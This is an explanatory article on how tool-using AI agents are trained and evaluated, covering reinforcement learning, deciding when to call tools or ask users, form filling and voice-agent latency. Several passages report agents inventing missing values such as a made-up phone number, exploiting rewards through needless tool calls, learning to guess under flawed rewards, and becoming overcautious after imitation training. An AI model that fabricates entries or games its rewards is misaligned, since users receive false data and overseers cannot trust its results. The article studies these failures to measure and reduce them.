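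They used these examples to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that could already use tools. Its accuracy on a shopping test rose from 35.8% to 42.5%, and its success rate on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, rose from 84.4% to 85.3%. Training the same model on two earlier datasets lowered its shopping accuracy by 24.2 and 20.8 points, respectively, and its customer-service success rate by 10.3 and 15.8 points. Their own data also lowered the customer-service success rate, to 80.2%, when they left out the staged requests and the repairs. The three datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the earlier ones lowered the scores.

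*Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) reports a more drastic failure, in which supervised training improved a 4-billion-parameter model's predictions of the recorded tokens but cut the number of tasks it completed from 28 to 2 out of 177. A developer who monitored only the loss would have thought the training was going well.

### Practising in simulated applications

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. These take place mostly in simulations, since an agent practising on real websites would send clinics and shops a stream of unwanted bookings. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. One update goes like this:

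1. Software sets up n identical copies of an application, and the agent attempts the same task in each. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly at random.
2. A program inspects the final state of each copy. In the simplest scheme, the reward r is 1 if everything is as the task requires and 0 otherwise.
3. Each attempt i receives an advantage, Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
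4. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A mask again excludes tool results.
5. The updated model makes fresh attempts, and the process repeats.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

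Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that this silence explains much of the trouble other groups have had with hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task that the agent completes one time in twenty, P is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32.

They tested the idea on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications with 457 functions, in which the agent acts by writing Python code. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, practised on 90 tasks. Each of the 90 updates used 32 attempts at every task, almost 260,000 attempts in total. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. On 168 new tasks, the trained model's average success rate was 83.2%, compared with 32.4% for the untrained model under the same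 limits. On 417 harder tasks, some in applications missing from the training set, training raised the rate from 19.7% to 66.1%.

When Pu and colleagues repeated the training with groups of eight, the model scored 16.4 points lower. Some of that drop may be because the model had a quarter as much practice overall. Each variant also had only one training run, so the smaller differences between variants may be partly luck.

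Reinforcement learning can also follow supervised training. Fei and colleagues used it to raise their 4-billion-parameter model's customer-service score from 85.3% to 91.2%. A 9-billion-parameter version started at 90.6% and gained only about one point.

### Credit for the result or for each step

When the reward depends only on the final result, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If an agent looks up the clinic's address twice for no reason and still completes the errand, training reinforces both lookups. If it takes 49 sensible steps and fails because of one bad step, training discourages all 50. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because sensible steps also appear in successful ones, but each attempt takes time and computing power.

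One alternative is partial credit for the result. Fei and colleagues use

R = (required changes made correctly) / (all required changes + U)

where U is a penalty for changes that nobody requested. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment and add a reminder. An agent that only moves the appointment scores 1/2. If it also changes the time of a work meeting by mistake, U is 1 and the score drops to 1/3.

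Other methods reward or penalise single steps. *Agent World Model* (2026) argues that rewarding outcomes alone may not be enough to regulate tool use. Its training software checks the format of each call and ends the attempt with a reward of −1 if a call is malformed, which also avoids using computing power on the rest of a failing attempt.

Pu and colleagues see partial credit as a workaround for making too few attempts. With groups of 32 attempts per task, their model scored 1.8 points lower when they rewarded the fraction of checks passed instead of complete success. They didn't run the same comparison with small groups, where partial credit should help most, or with rewards for single steps. Their result therefore doesn't show whether partial credit would help developers who can run only a few attempts per task.

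Some good behaviour, such as explaining a refusal clearly, leaves no record in a database. For these cases, *CM2* (2026) replaces the outcome check with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each turn of a conversation, and uses a language model to simulate the tools. This extends reinforcement learning to many more tasks, but the reward depends on how good the checklist is and how accurately the judge applies it.

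### Calling, asking and declining

A model shouldn't call a tool when the user has left out a necessary detail or when none of the tools fit the request. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested this decision using existing questions with known correct calls. They kept some questions unchanged, removed a required detail from others, and replaced others with related questions that the tool couldn't answer. For each of the 3,652 questions, a model can call a tool, ask for more information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because the test includes only questions that need a tool.

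Most models did badly. GPT-4o chose correctly 61% of the time, and it still produced a tool call in 26% of cases where no tools were available. Several open models scored below 50%.

Ross and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. The table's last column shows its accuracy on ordinary tool calls in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test.

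| Training | Correct decision | Calls when no tool exists | Correct ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use data | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| The same, plus When2Call examples to imitate | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Existing data, then pairs of better and worse responses | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Imitation made the model too cautious, so it missed some calls it should have made. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses avoided this for the 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter version still lost some accuracy on ordinary calls.

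Reinforcement learning can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to reward a small Qwen model for correct decisions on When2Call's training questions. The rate of calls to tools that didn't exist fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but the rate of unsupported direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, and overall accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 72.5%. The share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty also rose, from 34.5% to 70.2%, which is a problem for any harness that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to involve a person. The researchers then made the reward larger when the model assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to the wrong ones, and accuracy reached 80.8%, about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet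 4.

Deciding when to call a tool is no easier when the request is spoken. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turned 300 When2Call questions into audio, and the best of the seven models tested scored 71.9.

A model can recognise that a detail is missing and still call the tool without asking for it. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value. It mentioned the gap in its written reasoning 95% of the time but asked the user for the value only 65% of the time. In one case, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but hadn't given a phone number. At the end of its reasoning, the model decided to ask for the number, but its next output was a tool call with the made-up number +1234567890.

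Agents may call tools before they have the information they need partly because of their training data. Lu and colleagues estimate that about 87% of examples in two existing datasets require an immediate tool call. They built a more varied set of about 30,000 examples, many of them in pairs that differ in one condition, such as whether the user has given the phone number. In training, an attempt earns no reward if the agent makes the main call before it has the missing information. After training, the model asked correctly in 83.2% of the cases where it had detected missing information, up from 68.8%. An earlier method, LoopTool, reached 80.6%, so the new method's advantage on this measure is small.

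When2Call leaves out questions that a model could answer without help, where a tool call wastes time and money. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes such questions in tasks at three levels of difficulty, from those the model can usually solve alone to those it almost never can. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. Comparing the first two scores shows whether the tool helps on that task, and therefore whether the model chose well in the third run.

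### When training rewards the wrong thing

Rewarding an agent for correct answers does little to discourage needless searches, because they rarely make an answer wrong. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which often needed a web search, and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant label, resembling a reference to a web index, to the factual questions only. When they later put the label on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy was almost the same either way, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the needless searches.

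Labels suggesting computer code had little effect on the agent's use of Python. Yang and colleagues link this to how little the agent had improved at the mathematics, although it had become good at the search questions. If they are right, agents may pick up more of these habits as they become more capable, though the experiment covered only two tools. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches.

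An agent that gets a bonus for using tools can collect it by making pointless calls. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) therefore gives the bonus only for a call that runs successfully, does more than read data, and hasn't already been made with the same arguments in that attempt. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for ways search agents exploit their rewards through their tool calls.

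Guessed arguments are harder to catch, because a lucky guess produces the same final state as asking the user. Suppose each training task requires the agent to book at a particular branch of a clinic, the request doesn't say which, and the same branch is correct in 40% of the tasks. An agent that always picks that branch passes 40% of the checks. If the simulation has nobody to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask passes none, and GRPO will reinforce guessing.

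BFCL's multi-turn test has a flaw of this kind. Some of its conversations contain a turn where a necessary value or tool is missing and the model should ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scoring software skips this turn and the scripted user never replies to questions. They scored models' decisions on 223 such turns and on complete versions of the same requests, giving equal weight to acting on complete requests and not acting on incomplete ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth on the official score for the same conversations. Adding an instruction to act without asking questions raised its official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points but did not detectably improve its decisions.

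Many developers use BFCL to judge their training methods, but a higher score on its multi-turn conversations is weak evidence that a model has learned to ask for missing information. Lu and colleagues' results show why separate measurements are needed. Models trained with LoopTool and by the method of *Agent World Model* scored higher than the original Qwen3-8B on BFCL's multi-turn test, but they made up calls more often when there was no tool to call, in 64.3% and 65.9% of cases compared with 59.8%. Lu and colleagues' own method reduced the rate only to 56.1%.

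## How agents fill in forms and operate screens

An agent can move an entry in the user's calendar with one tool call because a developer has written a tool for the job. If a clinic offers only a web form designed for people, the agent has to work out much of what a tool's schema would have specified, such as which details the clinic needs and in what format.

### The clinic's form from top to bottom

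Suppose the form has two pages and a summary. The first page has boxes for the patient's name, date of birth, mobile number and current appointment. The second has a field for the preferred date, a list of times and a list of reasons for the change.

The agent starts by finding the fields. In *WebChallenger* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose web agent, the harness numbers the fields and the model outputs the numbers of those it needs to edit, such as "1, 7". The list may be incomplete at first because some fields appear only after a particular answer. For example, choosing "Other" as the reason for a change might open a box for details. Keerthana and Gupta (2026) call this a dependency in *CLAIRE*, a system for healthcare paperwork.

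The agent then works out what belongs in each field. A box labelled "Date" could be for the current appointment or the new one, depending on the heading above it, and "Name" could mean the patient or the person filling in the form. Older software, too, often confuses one kind of entry with another. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions job sites that classify an internship on a CV as full-time employment.

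The agent then finds the values to enter. Some are in the conversation, others are in the calendar, and the date of birth might be in an old registration form in the user's email. The agent has to convert each value to the format the clinic uses. A birthday on 3 May 1988 is written 03/05/1988 on a British form and 05/03/1988 on an American one, and both forms would accept either order.

To enter a value in a text box, the agent clicks and types. To choose from a list, it has to open the list, find the right option and select it. Some date pickers need a click for every month. An entry can change after the agent has made it, for instance when the page completes an address automatically, so it's worth rereading the field.

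When the agent presses "Continue", the page may show a message such as "Enter a valid mobile number" beside a box. The agent can treat this like an error from a tool, correcting the entry and trying again. But any number of the right length would clear the message, so Keerthana and Gupta's system is allowed to correct an entry only by changing its format or by using a corrected value already in the patient's record. If neither works, it blocks the form and leaves it for staff.

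To test these checks, Keerthana and Gupta put errors such as reversed dates and malformed identity numbers into some of their records. The full system completed every form correctly, but only half of them without the checking step. The forms were synthetic, and the system had a full description of each one and chose its entries in this test by fixed rules. The result is good evidence for checking entries, but little evidence of how well a language model would fill in an unfamiliar form.

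The form's second page replaces the first, so the agent needs its own record of what it has entered. On the summary page, it can check every entry against that record. The last button sends the clinic a request that somebody has to deal with, so the agent should stop before pressing it unless the user has already approved the submission.

### Known, inferred and unknown values

The slots of the older form-filling dialogue systems suit this record well. Partway through the clinic's form, it might look like this:

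| Field | Entry | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Joan Perry | User's profile | Known |
| Date of birth | 03/05/1988 | Registration form in email | Known |
| Current appointment | 08/12/2026, 10:00 | Calendar entry `evt_204` | Known |
| Preferred date | 10/12/2026 | "Later in the week", and the calendar | Inferred |
| Preferred time | 16:30 | "After work", and the calendar | Inferred |
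| Mobile number | | | Unknown |
| Reason for change | | | Unknown |

If two documents give different dates of birth, the agent can tell the user where it found each. The user most needs to check the inferred entries, since they could be wrong. Joan Perry, for example, may finish work at six. A harness can keep the table outside the model and block submission of the form while a required slot is unknown.

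An unknown slot leaves the agent with a choice between asking and guessing. If p is the probability that a guess is right, guessing is cheaper on average only when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong entry < cost of a question

If a question takes the user half a minute, and a wrong mobile number wastes 20 minutes because the clinic can't reach her, guessing saves time only if the guess is right more than 97.5% of the time. An agent can't guess a phone number that reliably. The reason for the change matters much less, and the agent can leave that field blank if it's optional.

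The calculation leaves out another problem with guessing, which is that an invented number looks just like a real one once the form is complete. Someone reading the form would notice an empty box, but probably not a plausible mobile number that belongs to a stranger.

Models still tend to invent missing values. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested how well they extract information from handwritten forms, and even the best on this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made up values for 7% of the empty fields. An agent that took Joan Perry's details from a scan of an old registration form could invent a value for an empty field and record it as known.

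Developers can train agents to ask the user for missing details or permission. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes training data that includes tasks based on 133 real forms from Tally, an online form service. Each task includes a point where the agent should ask the user, because a detail is missing, the request is vague or nobody has authorised a submission that can't be undone. A language model plays the user and supplies the detail or permission if the agent asks. The agent asks the user at least one question in 71% of the examples.

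### Three ways to read a page

A browser builds each page from code, and from that code it also produces an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen that was originally meant for screen readers. Part of the clinic's form might appear in it like this:

```
[7] textbox "Date of birth (DD/MM/YYYY)" required
[8] textbox "Mobile number" required
[9] button "Continue"
```

The model can then output a call such as `fill(7, "03/05/1988")`. The harness already knows which element has the number 7, so the model doesn't have to know where the box is on the screen. To choose the right box, the model relies on the web developer's labels. An unlabelled box may appear as `textbox ""`, and the model can't tell from that entry what the box is for. The page's full code contains more information than the tree, but it can be very long.

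An agent that works from screenshots receives a picture of the page. To enter the date of birth, it outputs `click(412, 318)` and then `type("03/05/1988")`, where the two numbers are a position in pixels. The agent can use almost any program that a person can, including those with no readable code. A screenshot shows only what is currently on the screen, so the agent has to scroll down and open lists to see the rest. A click that is slightly off may also select the wrong box.

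The third possibility is for the website itself to offer tools. WebMCP is a browser feature for this purpose from Google's Chrome team, and Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company, describes how agents use it. If the clinic adopted WebMCP, its page could offer a tool for changing appointments, and the model might output this call:

```json
{
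  "name": "request_appointment_change",
  "arguments": {
    "date_of_birth": "1988-05-03",
    "current": "2026-12-08T10:00",
    "preferred": "2026-12-10T16:30"
  }
}
```

The agent no longer has to find boxes or click on anything. The tools belong to the open page, so they can change with it. In a hotel-booking example from Cloudflare, a tool for filtering the results appears only after a search. The last tool, `complete_booking`, takes the guest's name and email address, then waits for a person to press "Confirm Reservation" in the browser.

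WebMCP helps only on sites that have adopted it, so most agents also need one of the other two methods. Sager, Meyer and colleagues recommend screenshots in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. They argue that page code varies a great deal between sites, and that researchers have often tested agents on code far tidier than a real site's. The survey came out in March 2026 but covers work published up to 2024, when models clicked much less accurately.

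An experiment with online questionnaires offers some support for their view. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), researchers removed descriptive cues from the page code. Agents that had only the code became much less accurate on questions about pictures, while a Qwen model that also had visual input lost less accuracy. But most models with visual input never completed the questionnaire in this set-up.

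### From missed clicks to completed bookings

About a year earlier, the main obstacle had been clicking in the right place. FormFactory consists entirely of web forms, unlike broader tests of computer use such as OSWorld. Its 25 forms include a loan application, an insurance claim and a consent form for surgery, each with 50 sets of details to enter. A model received a screenshot of the form and a document such as a CV, and had to produce all its clicks and typing for the page in one go.

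Li and colleagues scored clicks and values separately. A click counted if it selected the right element. A value counted if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if it never reached its box. These are the results, in per cent, for Qwen-VL-Max, which had the best overall scores of the six models:

| Type of field | Correct clicks | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 4.6 | 97.1 |
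| Drop-down list | 1.7 | 98.9 |
| Checkbox | 0 | 91.8 |
| Date | 0 | 98.6 |
| Complete form | 1.1 | 72.7 |

The model nearly always produced the right date but never clicked in the right place to enter it. None of the six models reached 5% on complete forms. Li and colleagues point out that the models had no training in giving exact pixel positions. Adding rulers along the edges of the screenshot improved clicking somewhat on simple forms but made little difference on complex ones. The models also couldn't look at the page again after a click to see changes such as an opened list.

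By August 2026, agents that worked from screenshots could complete whole bookings. nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and interface on 49 tasks across eight sites, in 2,352 runs. One task was to book a haircut and enter the customer's name, email address and phone number. The screenshot agents, built on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, passed in all 15 attempts. FormFactory's forms are more varied, so comparing the two results doesn't give the exact improvement, but a success rate near 1% no longer fairly describes how agents perform on an ordinary web form.

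| What the agent used | Success rate | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP tools (five set-ups) | 97–98% | $0.004–0.011 | 7–8 seconds |
| Page code and screenshots (Browser Use) | 94% | $0.091 | 24 seconds |
| Screenshots alone (three set-ups) | 86–91% | $0.020–0.108 | 23–45 seconds |
| Accessibility tree alone (Stagehand) | 84% | $0.026 | 22 seconds |

WebMCP is cheaper mainly because a tool returns a short result, while the other agents have to reread the page at every step. On the four longest tasks, which took 8 to 15 steps, it cost about a twelfth as much as the other methods but was no more reliable. If a task counts as solved when most attempts passed, the WebMCP set-ups solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and set-up, and the others solved 16.

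All five WebMCP failures came from one task, buying a T-shirt as a guest. WebMCP agents failed all 21 attempts at it, while two of the three screenshot set-ups passed every time. The most likely explanation is that the shop's tools didn't cover some step of the checkout. An agent that can use both the page and the tools could work around such a gap.

The agents that used only screenshots failed all 15 attempts to list the services offered by the studio that took the haircut bookings, while every other agent succeeded every time. The services are probably in a drop-down list, whose options are in the page code but not always visible in a screenshot. Browser Use, which had both the page code and screenshots, did better overall than the agents with only one of them, but it cost more than any agent except Anthropic's screenshot agent.

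WindTunnel was made by a company, nekuda, and every site in it had WebMCP tools, which a small clinic's site may well lack. Twenty-one of the tasks only required the agent to find information. Some checks were also loose. The agent was supposed to book the haircut with Jane Doe at the earliest available time, but the check looked only for a haircut under the customer's email address, so a booking with somebody else three weeks later would have passed. The cost differences are large enough to hold despite these problems, but the success rates for bookings may be slightly too high.

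### Scanned and PDF forms

Some clinics still send new patients a registration form as a PDF. If the PDF is fillable, it contains named fields, and the agent can write to them much as it would on a web page. A flat PDF or a scan contains only a picture of the form, with no field marked after a label such as "Date of birth", so the agent has to place each piece of text by its position on the page.

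*CommonForms* (2025) describes two steps for turning a flat form into a fillable one. Software first detects where the text boxes and checkboxes should go, then groups them with their labels. *CommonForms* addresses the first step. It uses fillable forms from the internet as training examples because the files already record where their fields are.

*FormGym* (Toles, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could fill in such pictures directly. It used four American car-loan applications with 357 fields in total, two banking forms that required looking up details in a database, and 50 other forms with one blank each. For the car loans, the agent received the applicant's details either as text or on another completed form. Agents placed text with calls such as `PlaceText(x, y, value)`, and an entry counted as correct if its value was right and its centre lay inside the field. The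 final version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

The table gives the percentage of fields each system filled in correctly. FieldFinder is a small model trained to find a field from its name. When the main model requests the location of "Date of birth", for example, FieldFinder returns the coordinates of a box around the blank space.

| System | Car loans, details as text | Car loans, details on another form | Banking | Single blanks |
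|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o with FieldFinder | 17.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 with FieldFinder | 14.9 | 7.2 | 32 | 52 |
| OpenAI Operator | 18.3 | 3.9 | 36 | 50 |
| Claude Computer Use | 10.6 | 1.4 | 44 | 68 |

The last two systems operated a photo editor through its normal graphical interface. They often ran out of the five minutes allowed for each page. Filling in one page of a car-loan form cost about a dollar.

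When Toles and colleagues gave the models the exact centre of every field, GPT-4o got 77% of fields right and Claude 3.7 got 82%. They conclude that about four in five errors came from putting text in the wrong place, and the rest from misunderstanding the document or losing track of the task. In some runs, a model tried to place text only 71 times on forms with 357 fields. The models almost never used the command for deleting mistakes. GPT-4o once suggested that the user query the database herself, and then signed the bottom of the page "Your Name".

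These models are old now, and their low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 perform. The researchers' advice is less outdated. They recommend that a qualified person proofread every form an agent has filled in, because many forms have legal force, and that agents only suggest where a signature should go.

### Correct fields and correct forms

Spreadsheet forms also require an agent to put each value in the right place. *CRAFT* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) collected 327 of these forms, such as expense claims and compliance questionnaires, and tested newer models on them. The agent received all the details in a written instruction for 200 forms, and had to find them in about five files per form for the other 127. A field counted as correct only if the right value was in the right cells, and a form counted only if every field was correct, including those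 that should stay blank.

CRAFT is also the name of the researchers' own agent. They tested it with two small models, chosen partly to keep the cost of the experiments down:

| Model | Source of the details | Correct fields | Correct forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Instruction | 59.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Several files | 66.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Instruction | 41.6% | 9.5% |
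| GPT-5.4 mini | Several files | 60.7% | 9.5% |

If each of a form's n fields were correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect form would be

P(form) = pⁿ

The forms with a written instruction have about 27 fields each. At 59.7% accuracy per field, the formula gives about one perfect form in a million, but Gemini filled in nearly one in six perfectly. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain forms. That makes sense, because an agent that misreads a form's layout will put many values in the wrong cells, but it may get everything right on a form with a simple layout.

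Field accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many forms someone will have to correct. When the two models had several files to search, their field accuracy was within six percentage points, but Gemini completed more than four times as many forms without an error. In Keerthana and Gupta's tests, the method that got more fields right completed fewer forms correctly. Matching values to fields by their visible labels got 78% of fields right but only 15% of forms, because it often missed fields that appeared after an earlier answer. Matching by the identifiers in the page code got 71% of fields and 39% of forms right. It failed badly on versions of a form with disguised identifiers but could complete others perfectly.

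Even at 99% accuracy per field, nearly one 27-field form in four would contain a mistake if errors were independent. How much a mistake matters depends on the field. A clinic can manage without a reason for the change, but it may be unable to find the patient if the date of birth is wrong.

Some errors make others more likely. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to order business cards using an approval document, an email and an old card, and to split an account number across several cells. It overwrote the label "Account Number", which showed what belonged in the cells beside it. CRAFT looks for such damage, restores the original labels, identifies the answer cells again, and protects entries that are already correct. Without the step that re-identifies answer cells, the share of perfect forms fell from 43.3% to about 3% among forms whose details came from several files.

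*FormBharo* (2026) describes an agent that fills in enrolment forms over the phone for a maternal and child health programme in rural India. The accuracy of the agent's individual components didn't predict how many forms the whole system completed, because some errors spread to later stages while others disappeared. Fixed rules corrected many of the model's mistakes, so the programme could use a smaller and cheaper model. Testing such an agent on whole forms is therefore more informative than testing its components separately.

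### Reviewing each suggestion in Chrome

Google takes a more cautious approach with its Chrome browser, which suggests entries while the person fills in the form. Chrome has long filled in names, addresses and card numbers. *Chrome now helps you fill in passport, driver’s license, vehicle information* (Jersch, 2025) announced that it could also enter official document numbers and handle complicated forms better. Chrome asks for confirmation before filling anything in, according to Digital Watch's *Google enhances Chrome autofill while privacy experts urge caution*.

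*Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill* (Li, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google began adding suggestions from the user's email to Chrome's autofill, a feature it had previewed in May. *Chrome can now pull autofill suggestions straight from Gmail* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that when the user taps a box on a form, Chrome may offer an order number, a parcel tracking number or a flight booking code from Gmail. Tapping the suggestion highlights its source, and the user can remove it. The feature is available in the United States to people who have turned on Personal Intelligence, the setting that lets Gemini use their Google data.

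This is close to the slot table, with the source available when the user needs to judge the value. If Chrome picks the booking code for last month's flight, the user has a good chance of noticing before it goes into the form. But the feature requires giving Gemini access to an inbox full of private information. Google says the sensitive data remains encrypted, but Oberoi notes that Google's policy allows it to use data shared through Personal Intelligence to personalise advertisements. It is unclear whether this applies to form suggestions.

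Reviewing each value works well when the user already has the form open and needs a code from an old email. It would save Joan Perry little time on the clinic's form, because she knows her own date of birth and would still have to do the slow part, which is comparing her calendar with the clinic's free times.

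## How speech is joined to text generation and tool calls

When an agent has to phone a clinic instead of using its website, it has less time to work. It can reread a web page as often as it needs to, but the receptionist speaks once, at her own pace, and expects an answer almost immediately. Many agents handle phone calls with a cascade, which chains a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, much as Google Duplex did in 2018. A speech-to-speech model instead takes in and produces audio directly.

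### The phone call to the clinic, stage by stage

Suppose the receptionist says, "I've nothing on Thursday, but I could do Friday at half past four." A cascade deals with this as follows:

1. The phone line delivers her voice as 8,000 measurements a second, which software passes on in short frames of, say, 20 milliseconds.
2. A voice activity detector marks the frames that contain speech. After a brief silence, endpointing software decides whether she has finished her turn or only paused.
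3. Meanwhile, the recogniser transcribes her words as they arrive, and settles on a final text soon after she stops.
4. The language model receives the transcript along with the rest of the context. Friday was free when the agent looked this morning, but the model checks again by outputting a call to `list_events` for 11 December.
5. The harness runs the tool call and adds the result to the context.
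6. The model runs a second time and writes, "Friday at half past four is fine, thank you."
7. The synthesiser starts turning the first words into audio while the model is still writing the rest.
8. The audio travels back to the receptionist.

Steps 4 to 6 are the ordinary agent loop, so a developer can use any text model and any tool in a cascade. The separate stages also make mistakes fairly easy to trace, as in the older dialogue systems. But the transcript leaves out the receptionist's tone and timing. "Friday at half past four" looks much the same whether she is offering the slot or wondering aloud if it's free.

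### Adding up the delay

People answer one another quickly. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, cite research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was between 0 and 200 milliseconds. A cascade takes longer because its delays add up:

L = t_in + t_end + t_model + t_synth + t_out

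Here t_in and t_out are the delays in getting audio to and from the agent, t_end is the wait before the software decides the speaker has finished, t_model is the time to the language model's first words, and t_synth is the time to the first synthesised audio. Speech recognition usually adds nothing to the sum because it finishes during t_end.

Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the delays of agents that negotiate freight prices in Spanish. In 77 conversations per system, a program played recorded lines to the agent and timed the wait from the listener's side. The table gives their medians for a cascade built with LiveKit, a software framework for voice agents. The synthesis figure comes from *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), which used the same supplier.

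| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Audio reaches the agent | 423 |
| Endpointing (recognition takes 237 of these) | 578 |
| Language model's first words | 680 |
| First synthesised audio | about 220 |
| Audio reaches the listener | 214 |
| Sum | about 2,115 |
| Measured wait, without a tool call | 2,110 |
| Extra wait with a tool call | 1,121 |

The medians of separate stages don't have to add up to the median of the whole, so the close match is partly luck. Still, moving the audio took almost as long as getting the first words from the language model. A second cascade, built with the Pipecat framework, used the same recogniser, model and synthesiser but ran on the same computer as the test program. Its median wait without a tool call was 1,807 milliseconds. None of these conversations went over the telephone network, which would add more delay.

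The tools in this test only checked a price or recorded an outcome, so most of the extra second probably came from the second pass through the model. A slow booking system would add more delay.

The third system was GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. Its median wait was the shortest overall, at 2,445 milliseconds compared with 2,616 for Pipecat. But Pipecat was faster in responses without a tool call (1,807 against 2,145) and in those with one (2,811 against 3,069). GPT-Live's overall median was lower because it used tools in only a third of its responses, compared with two thirds for Pipecat.

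OpenAI's published latency for GPT-Live is 0.8 seconds, about a third of the listener's wait in this test. Most of the difference was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. The waits reported by the two cascade frameworks were also shorter than the listener's, by 9% and 22%. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing latencies measured between different start and end points, which rules out many comparisons between published figures. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of about one second for health-related conversations, half of it for the language model. *TASTE2* (2026) tested voice mode in ChatGPT's phone app in March and measured waits of 1.1 seconds after a short question and 2.2 seconds after a minute of speech.

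A cascade can save time by starting work before it detects that the speaker has finished. In *Voice-Light* (2026), the median delays for endpointing, the model's first word and the first synthesised audio add up to 1,282 milliseconds. The median wait was 667 milliseconds when the system could use a reply it had prepared early and 1,513 when it couldn't. These figures come from only 13 turns. If the speaker carries on, the prepared reply is wasted. Xu and colleagues describe another system that predicts the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead, which cut the average wait by about half a second but increased speculative computing by 28%.

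### Models that take in and produce audio

A speech-to-speech model needs audio in a form it can predict, much as a text model predicts tokens. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) presented an early speech-to-speech model that is also full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. According to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), Moshi's audio encoder cuts speech into 80-millisecond frames and turns each frame into eight tokens, which makes 100 tokens per second of speech. The first token in each frame mainly records what the person said, and the other seven record how it sounded.

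Moshi handles three streams in parallel: the other person's audio, its own audio and its own text. The text stream, known as the inner monologue, contains the words that Moshi is speaking. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), one network reads all three streams at each step and predicts the next text token, and a second network then predicts the eight audio tokens. If the clinic's receptionist were talking to Moshi, a few steps might look like this in simplified form:

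| Step | Receptionist's audio | Moshi's text | Moshi's audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "…four" | padding | silence |
| 2 | silence | `Friday` | "Fri…" |
| 3 | silence | padding | "…day" |
| 4 | "mm-" | `works` | "wor…" |
| 5 | "-hmm" | padding | "…ks" |

*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) points out that most of the text stream is padding, because speaking a word takes several steps while writing it takes only one or two tokens. Moshi needs no separate software to detect when the other person has finished speaking, because it predicts its own speech or silence at every step and keeps receiving the other person's audio while it talks. Xu and colleagues give its latency as 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice.

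Leaving out the recogniser can greatly shorten the wait. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) found that a speech model produced its first token within about 40 milliseconds nine times out of ten, compared with about 800 milliseconds for a recogniser followed by a text model. But that text model could not start until the transcript was finished. A recogniser that transcribes while the person is speaking removes much of the delay, which helps explain why GPT-Live had no clear lead over Pipecat.

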